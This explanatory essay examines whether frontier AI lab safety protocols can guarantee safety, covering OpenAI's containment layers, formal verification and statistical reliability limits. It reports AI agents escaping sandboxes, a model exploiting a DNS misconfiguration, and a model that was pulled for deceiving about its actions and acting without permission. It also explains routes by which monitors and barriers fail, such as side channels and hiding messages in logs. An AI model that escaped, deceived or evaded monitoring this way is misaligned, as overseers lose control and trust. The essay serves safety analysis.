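# Can laboratory-wide safety protocols guarantee the safety of advanced AI research?

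## What a laboratory-wide protocol is and what a guarantee would mean

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Its laboratory-wide protocol is the full set of technical, organisational and procedural safeguards that governs how it trains, tests and uses those models. The protocol includes network settings, isolation software, review meetings, on-call rotas and the rules about who may stop a run. It might allow the laboratory to guarantee that a stated harm will not happen, or only to say that the harm is now less likely. Several kinds of assurance, meaning justified confidence in a safety claim, lie between those two.

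### What happens before a release

A laboratory first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks, the model writes and runs code, searches for information or operates applications. Alongside training, staff run evaluations to find out what the model can do, including whether it can break into computer systems. For some of these tests, they use versions of the model without the usual refusals. The next step is internal deployment, in which the laboratory's own staff use the model before or without public release. The last step is release to customers, though some models are never released.

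So a model may run code and use tools for a long time before any customer sees it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were never passengers. Transformer also lists less conspicuous ways harm could occur. An employee could misuse a model that has no guardrails, an intruder could gain access to it through weak security, and a model that writes research code could skew the experiments that its successors depend on.

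Companies began publishing parts of their protocols in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve policies published by then. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development, the commitment that matters most for preventing harm before release.

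### OpenAI's protocol in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, covers the whole path from training to release. OpenAI groups its protections into four layers:

- **Alignment** is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight.
- **Sandboxing** confines the model to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which its actions should have no outside effect.
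- **Blocking safeguards** stop a forbidden action when the model attempts it, whatever the reason for the attempt.
- **Monitoring** is automated and human checking of a model's actions and reasoning, with power to raise an alert or stop the run.

Containment means limiting what a model can reach or affect, for example by sandboxing it or cutting its network off from the internet. Using several layers of safeguards at once is called defence in depth. If one safeguard fails, that failure should not by itself cause harm.

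OpenAI's reliance on each layer changes over three stages. In the research stage, it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines (simulated computers) separate the work from the physical machine, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The model practises browsing on a stored copy of the web, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes as an "offline world". The isolation is incomplete, because OpenAI reduced the outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

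In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to much more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which draws on the same account. OpenAI now relies less on containment and more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, with particular attention to attempts to get round restrictions or send data out. In the third stage, external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get the model. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and at each stage OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

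OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

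The stop goes through a central service called Control Room (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identifier, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes too often to be relied on for a critical protection.

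Together, the August targets and the stop time allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the end of the model's activity. The targets are for the slow case, and a team may act much sooner. OpenAI also recommended alerts that pause a run automatically in its guidelines of 29 September, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises.

### Who decides, and who can stop work

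When a decision must be made within minutes, the company's on-call teams make it, or a monitoring system sends the stop request automatically. Larger decisions go through a hierarchy made up entirely of company staff and board members, as set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee can also delay a release until a model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

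OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the company's decisions to capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet that standard. By August 2026 the company had evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers duties under European Union law, so no single text can be called the protocol.

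OpenAI has used its power to stop work on its models. It paused RL training of its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer, and it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a containment failure on 20 September. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

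### Five strengths of claim

A laboratory that says its protocol makes research safe could mean any of at least five things. From strongest to weakest:

1. **Proof from stated assumptions.** The harm cannot happen as long as every assumption on a written list is true.
2. **A numerical bound held with stated confidence.** The probability of the harm, per run or per year, is below a given figure, and the evidence supports that figure at a given level of confidence.
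3. **An argued case that risk is acceptable.** A structured argument, with evidence for its steps, leads to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable in a stated context. Engineers call this a safety case.
4. **Certified conformity with procedure.** An assessor confirms that the laboratory followed its written procedures.
5. **Risk reduction without a bound.** The safeguards make the harm less likely than it would otherwise be, and nobody puts a limit on the risk that remains.

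A guarantee here means a claim that a stated harm will not happen, or will stay below a stated probability, given written assumptions. Only the first two are guarantees in this sense. The order reflects how much information each claim gives about the harm itself, not how well supported the claim is. A careful safety case can deserve more trust than a numerical bound based on poor data.

OpenAI's statements fall at different points on this scale. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it conceded that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse by customers without severely impeding defensive work, and it offered layered safeguards to mitigate the risk, which is the fifth strength. On training, it aims for the third strength, and The Indian Express quotes it as describing safety cases as "an aspirational north star". But *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also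 quotes the company as saying that it "must always be able to prevent" unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. Taken literally, this would require something close to the first strength.

### One sentence, read five ways

Nobody can prove or refute the claim "this model will not reach the live internet during training" without first defining "reach". The model behind the September failure exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, to get a message to an outside chatbot. This access was limited, so under a rule against "arbitrary" access a laboratory could argue that it did not count. Here "reach" means exchanging any data with an outside machine without the laboratory's authorisation. This excludes authorised connections, such as those for logging, unless the model finds a way to use them for something else.

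With a **proof**, the laboratory asserts that no sequence of actions by the model can produce such an exchange, provided that a long list of assumptions is true. Among other things, the network in operation must match the one the engineers analysed, the isolation software must contain no exploitable flaw, the hardware must carry no signals that the analysis left out, and no employee may open a connection by hand. If the model escaped while every assumption was true, the proof must contain an error. It is more likely that an assumption was false, for example because of a DNS mistake. The proof would then still be valid as mathematics, but it would not apply to the laboratory's actual network.

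A **numerical bound** might state that at most one training run in 1,000 will involve an escape, with 95% confidence. This allows for some escapes. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and runs were independent, a laboratory that made 100 runs would have about one chance in ten of seeing at least one escape. The chance of two or more would be below one in 200, so seeing that many would make the bound hard to defend. Even if no escape occurred, a critic could challenge the bound by showing that the supporting data came from weaker models or a different network.

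In an **argued case**, the laboratory might reason that the model has little tendency to seek outside access, that the barriers would probably hold if it did, that monitors would notice an attempt in time, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires an approved case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj, and it includes large-scale attacks on its own defences in the evidence. A critic defeats the case by finding an escape route that nobody considered, or evidence that does not support the step it is cited for. The argument might still hold after an escape that staff caught within minutes, if it had allowed for one. Because "acceptable" is a judgement, someone outside the company could agree with every factual step and still reject the conclusion.

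**Certified conformity** is a claim about the staff rather than the model. The assessor reports that the staff disconnected the training cluster, carried out the required attack tests, registered each job with Control Room and held the reviews. A single unregistered job would make the report false, but an escape by the model would not if everyone had followed the procedures.

A claim of **risk reduction** is true if escapes are less likely than they would be with the previous safeguards. A laboratory could have ten escapes and still be right, if the previous safeguards would have led to twenty. Refuting the claim would require a comparison in which the new safeguards made no difference or made escapes more likely, and few laboratories would return to the previous safeguards to make that comparison.

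### Why following the procedure is not the same as being safe

A laboratory can follow its safety protocol fully and still be unsafe, because the required steps may not be enough for the model it is working on. Before OpenAI widened its monitoring in August 2026, it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training run or evaluation that used tools. A laboratory could have followed that policy exactly and left a tool-using evaluation unmonitored. A protocol can also become outdated while everyone follows it, because the next model may get past a barrier that held against the last one.

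A certificate of conformity is also worth more when the procedure uses "must" and gives a number. In the November account, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and in August the company "aims" to send alerts within 30 minutes. Staff who skip the group, or send an alert after two hours, have arguably broken no rule. Even with binding wording, someone has to show separately that the required steps prevent the harm.

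### Why one secure layer does not secure the laboratory

Control Room has the most definite figure in OpenAI's protocol, a 35-second limit, but its scope is narrow. The 35 seconds begin when the stop instruction arrives. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must first notice the problem and decide to intervene, and that the underlying research process may keep running after the model stops producing output. A program the model had already launched might therefore continue. The system also covers only research infrastructure. Even if OpenAI proved that the 35-second limit always holds, that would not guarantee protection against an attack that nobody noticed.

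Several layers work better than one, but the gain depends on whether they fail independently. If four layers each miss one dangerous event in 100, and their failures are independent, all four will miss the same event once in 100 million. But if a single fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure, also defeats all four at once in one event per 1,000, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 1,000. That is roughly 100,000 times worse, and improving any single layer will barely change it.

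Some of OpenAI's layers are visibly linked in this way. Its monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning, so a model that has learned to deceive weakens both alignment and monitoring. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to keep pace, but a flaw shared by the defending models could then affect every layer they maintain.

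A guarantee that a model is contained during training also stops applying once employees connect the model to the internet and the company's code, because it covers only the sealed training cluster. Even without such a connection, a model in a perfect sandbox could cause harm by falsifying experimental results, which researchers would then take out of the sandbox themselves.

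## What can be formally proved about a laboratory

A group of researchers argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to offer either a proof from stated assumptions or a sound numerical bound, the two strongest claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

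### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues start with the weakness of testing. Testers can miss serious faults, as they did with ChatGPT. Users got round its safety precautions within a day of release, despite months of evaluation. Someone could also plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. And good results carry over to real use only if real use resembles the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

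Their alternative has three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a training cluster, the world model would describe the machines, their connections and their software, and the specification might forbid unauthorised traffic out of the cluster.

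If the verifier must approve each output before it takes effect, nobody has to understand the AI system, which can be as opaque as today's models. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so a laboratory could also let an untrusted AI search for proofs and trust only the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). They reason that computation is dangerous only when it leads to harmful actions, so engineers can put precise limits on those actions and demand a safety proof for each one. They also want people to have extremely high confidence in safety, which a safe outcome alone would not provide. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, accept however that there may be other routes to a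 guarantee, and they want testing to continue alongside this research.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much model error weakens it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps, then the probability that the system is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only about 37% for a million steps. The proof is valid in both cases, but the chance of at least one model error grows with the number of steps.

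### What the seL4 proof covers

Some isolation software has already been formally verified. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program can use. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists the three main properties its developers proved. Functional correctness means the kernel behaves as its specification states, integrity means a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means a program cannot read data without permission. On some platforms the proof extends to the compiled kernel, so users do not have to trust the compiler that translated the source code. But the seL4 project warns that not every property has been proved for every platform and configuration.

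The correctness proof also rules out whole classes of programming error, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers often use such errors to take over a machine, and the model inside the sandbox may be very good at finding them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, reports in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. These flaws let an attacker with ordinary user access take complete control of the machine. If a laboratory builds its sandbox on a kernel without such a proof, its staff have to find and fix such flaws before the model finds them.

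According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme between 2012 and 2017 that built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attack teams could not break it. This is good evidence that formal verification works on real machines, though those teams did not have today's AI models to help them.

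The main drawback of formal verification has been the labor it requires. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. A training cluster runs far more code than seL4 contains.

### What staff must keep true

The seL4 proof depends on assumptions about everything around the kernel. If a laboratory used seL4 to isolate a model, its staff would have to deal with at least five:

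- **Hardware.** The processor and memory must behave as their specifications state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Staff can choose the machines and guard them, but they depend on the manufacturer for the design.
- **Initial state.** The startup code must load the right kernel and set it up correctly, because the proof applies only from then on. Staff must control what each machine loads and prevent anyone from replacing it.
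- **Configuration.** The kernel enforces whatever permissions an engineer gives it. If someone gives the model's partition access to the network card by mistake, the kernel will correctly let the model use it. Staff must check this again after every change.
- **Devices.** Network cards and similar devices can read and write memory directly, without the processor's usual checks. As seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains, the driver software for such a device must itself be verified, or a verified component must check its memory accesses. This would be demanding in a training cluster, which relies on large numbers of fast network cards and AI chips.
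- **Side channels.** Two programs can sometimes communicate through effects that the mathematical model leaves out, such as how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but excludes timing channels. Researchers who examined common x86 and Arm processors found some that software could not close, because the chips had no instruction for clearing the relevant state. Staff can reduce the risk by never running sealed and connected work on the same processor.

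The configuration is probably the weakest of these in a research laboratory, because researchers change it all the time. The developers can finish the kernel proof once, but staff must keep its assumptions true on every machine for as long as the model runs. Part of this work could be automated. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the system if any appear. A laboratory could similarly compare the live configuration with the verified one and stop the job if they differ. It could also let each approval expire after a fixed time, so that the verifier has to cover only a short period.

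### The argument from the halting problem

There is a well-known argument that no proof could ever guarantee containment. Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, circulated it in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. They start from a best case in which people can write, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of control strategies that guarantee that a superintelligence harms nobody. They then ask whether anyone could guarantee containment even in that case. Their argument builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The steps are:

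1. Suppose a program H could take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program stops.
2. Use H to write a program D. Given the text of a program, D asks H whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.
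4. Next, suppose a checker C could take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether running the program would harm people.
5. Take any program P and input x, and write a new program that simulates P on x without outside effects and then does something harmful if the simulation stops. This new program causes harm exactly when P stops on x.
6. C could therefore solve the halting problem by checking the new program. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, C cannot exist either.

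The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that many press summaries presented the argument as proof that complex AI without unintended consequences is impossible. If that were right, it would also count against formal verification in general, which engineers already use successfully.

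The argument rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applies the same theorem to military robots, notes that an algorithm can still answer the halting question for some inputs. A laboratory could therefore use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. This checker would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as the definition of harm and the other assumptions were right.

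A laboratory can also avoid the question by restricting what programs can do. If the harmful act in step 5 is sending a packet to the internet, the argument shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will send one. But if the kernel gives programs in the sandbox no access to a network device, and no program outside the sandbox relays their messages, then none of them can send a packet, whether or not they ever stop. This is a proof about one fixed kernel and its configuration, so the engineers do not have to predict what the model will do.

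The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A deterministic computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so within that many steps it must either stop or start repeating itself. Its behaviour can therefore always be worked out in principle, but even 1,000 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the practical obstacle to verifying large systems is their size.

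### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A more serious objection is that the world model may be impossible to build. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that a prover needs. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very hard to get models and data on starting conditions that are accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

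In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about proposals that would require a model of human biology. He compares them to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because systems restricted in this way would not be competitive with generally capable ones.

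Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the claim that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not misleading. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

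The argument from dangerous plans seems the weakest of these replies. An AI that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and it can correct its mistakes along the way. A verifier has to be right about every output it approves, including ones whose effects nobody can predict well. The point about written assumptions is stronger, but it supports the claim that world models are useful, not that guarantees are available. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if nobody can build an accurate enough model for some specification, then presumably no method can ensure that the specification is met.

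Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to make proofs much more routine, and there is now some evidence for this. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. But the benchmark supplied the specifications. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's verification programme and is another of the 17 authors, writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Easier proofs therefore help a great deal with software but do not by themselves answer Dickson's objection about the physical world.

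### Two specifications compared

How much of this dispute matters to a laboratory depends on what the laboratory wants to prove. The claim "no person is harmed" involves far more of the world than the claim "no packet leaves this network."

Proving that no person is harmed would require formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both are hard to define in general and that harm has disputed edge cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice, because the effect of advice may depend on many facts about the person and the situation. A laboratory could substitute something easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system under pressure to perform well might satisfy the substitute and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

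The world model would also have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things that each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict exactly what anyone will do, but a wide set will include misuse of almost any piece of information, so the verifier will approve almost nothing. Narrowing the set would allow more approvals, but it may leave out a misuse that someone actually commits.

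To prove that no packet leaves this network, the laboratory needs to model only the equipment and software at the network's edge. The network has a finite number of connections, a packet has a precise definition, and an engineer can detect a violation by recording the traffic. Such a proof is much closer to what the seL4 developers have already done.

Because some outside connections, such as those for logging, are authorised, the laboratory would have to prove that packets go only to approved machines. Even then, a model could hide a message in an approved log entry. The value of the proof also depends on where the engineers draw the boundary. The model's own machine might never contact the outside, while a name server elsewhere in the cluster forwards that machine's requests to the internet. A message could then get out even though the proof about the model's machine was correct.

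The same contrast can appear within a single machine. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier targets. Engineers could plausibly prove that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a fixed list, since this only requires comparing strings of letters. Proving that it rejects every sequence that could make someone ill would require biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has. The other easy targets that Dalrymple and colleagues list, such as logins that cannot work without the right credentials and chips with a remote off switch, also concern what a device does rather than what happens to people as a result.

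### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, initially led by Dalrymple, has moved towards the easier kind of specification. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

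The other reason was the speed of AI progress. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities the gatekeeper approach needed. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said the team now seemed much less valuable because he expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

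By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, with aims that included containing AI agents. The May call set out eight-week cycles for this work: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one week to review the results. The attack tests for problems that can remain even when a proof is correct, since the specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in real use. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and has not yet shown whether the approach works at the scale of a laboratory.

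ARIA's call excludes misconfigured systems, manipulation of staff, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from these proofs and leaves them to other layers of defence. It estimates that attacks that do not rely on phishing, other manipulation of people or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. That figure covers the whole economy and may not apply to an AI laboratory, but it suggests that perfect software would leave much of the problem unsolved.

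### Which parts of a protocol are open to proof

The same division applies to each part of a laboratory's protocol. The middle column below lists properties that engineers could reasonably try to prove under the right assumptions. Listing a property does not mean that any laboratory has proved it.

| Part of the protocol | Open to proof | Not open to proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | The kernel gives a program no access to memory outside its partition | The hardware has no unknown side channels |
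| Network barriers | The filter forwards only the traffic that its rules allow | The rules forbid everything dangerous |
| Stop system | A model without permission produces no more output | Someone notices the problem in time |
| Blocking and monitoring | Every action passes through a check before it takes effect | The check recognises every harmful action |
| Review | A job cannot start without a recorded approval | The reviewers made the right decision |
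| Alignment | A small network meets a precise specification for a defined set of inputs | A frontier model behaves as intended in new situations |

OpenAI's Control Room seems well suited to formal proof because its central rule, no output without permission, is simple. The 35-second limit would be harder to prove because it also depends on how quickly the network and machines respond.

Engineers could also try to combine proofs about parts of the protocol into a proof about the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how to do this for complex systems by splitting the overall requirement into requirements for each component. But some components, especially the AI model and the staff, have no complete formal specification. The laboratory would have to make an assumption about how often they fail and support it with evidence other than a proof.

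## How much evidence a numerical guarantee needs

When a laboratory cannot prove that a safeguard works, it can try to measure how often the safeguard fails. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have set target failure rates for decades, so their figures are a natural starting point.

### Targets for aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable". Its *AC 25.1309-1B* puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A "catastrophic" failure is one that causes several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Since each aeroplane has many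 critical systems, they do not think the target unreasonable.

The FAA generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient, because the analysis itself is uncertain. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic.

The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and proposed another of one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, explains that such goals do not replace regulations or defence in depth. He adds that in practice the staff had not attached confidence levels when they compared plants with the goals. A target used this way is weaker than a bound with a stated confidence level.

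### Thresholds for frontier AI

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds like OpenAI's instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and many judge risk relative to a baseline, such as what people can already do without the model. They do not all use the same baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% on one criterion, whether the company states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability.

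OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, for example, refers to a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. Testing cannot show that a laboratory has kept a risk below "meaningful" until someone gives the word a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites recent proposals to do this with quantitative risk tiers and models of particular harm scenarios. The calculations below use the earlier example of at most one escape per 1,000 training runs, which is very lenient by aviation standards.

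### What a clean record can show

Suppose that each trial of a safeguard fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

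Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on one machine, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
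| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A laboratory that completed 100 frontier training runs without an escape could claim only that the escape rate is below about 3% per run. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 runs without an escape. If one run in the series did result in an escape, it would need about 4,700 runs.

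Counting actions instead of runs does not reduce the amount of testing needed. If a model takes 100,000 actions in each run, keeping the chance of an escape below one in 1,000 per run requires a rate below about one in 100 million per action. Showing that takes 300 million actions without an escape, which is still 3,000 runs. Actions within a run are also less likely to be independent than separate runs are, since the model may carry the same plan from one action to the next.

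### The results of 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined what this means for software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, so engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

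The two NASA researchers then asked whether engineers could demonstrate high reliability sooner by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They extended the trend from an earlier experiment in which testers had removed faults from six programs. By their projection, testers would have to remove 23 faults from one of the programs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or stop trying to demonstrate the higher ones by experiment.

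Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. An observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and then sees it run for a given time without failure, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to have seen it run for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also found that repairs brought diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000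 years of execution.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view, but they objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to other questions, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

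A numerical guarantee is more feasible for a safeguard that seldom has to act, because engineers can test it far more often than they will need it. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets even their extreme target, if each test took a tenth of a second. OpenAI's stop service, Control Room, might be a candidate for this kind of testing. At 35 seconds per test, 3,000 successful stops would take about 29 hours. Three million would take 12 days with 100 tests running at a time. The result would cover only conditions like those in the tests, though, and a real emergency might come when the network is overloaded or when a model is interfering with it.

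### Which assumptions AI research breaks

The rule of three assumes one fixed system, but training keeps changing the model. Littlewood and Strigini described a milder form of this problem in software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and they saw no way to gain confidence in it except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Reinforcement learning alters the whole model at every update, with the aim of making it more capable. Failure-free trials of one version are therefore weak evidence about the version that exists a few days later.

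A laboratory could instead count each finished model as one trial of its training method. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this case too. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the method and sees it succeed in all n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next model is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the previous ten, but laboratories train new models to be different.

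The trials must also be a fair sample of real use. Testers of ordinary software can record how customers use a program and base their tests on that pattern. But a model trying to get past a barrier does not act at random. It might find on the first day a flaw that random inputs would trigger once in a billion attempts, so the failure rate depends on the model's skill and how likely it is to search for flaws, as well as on the barrier. Red-team attacks, in which testers try to break the defences, are closer to a deliberate search by a model, but they measure only what the testers could find.

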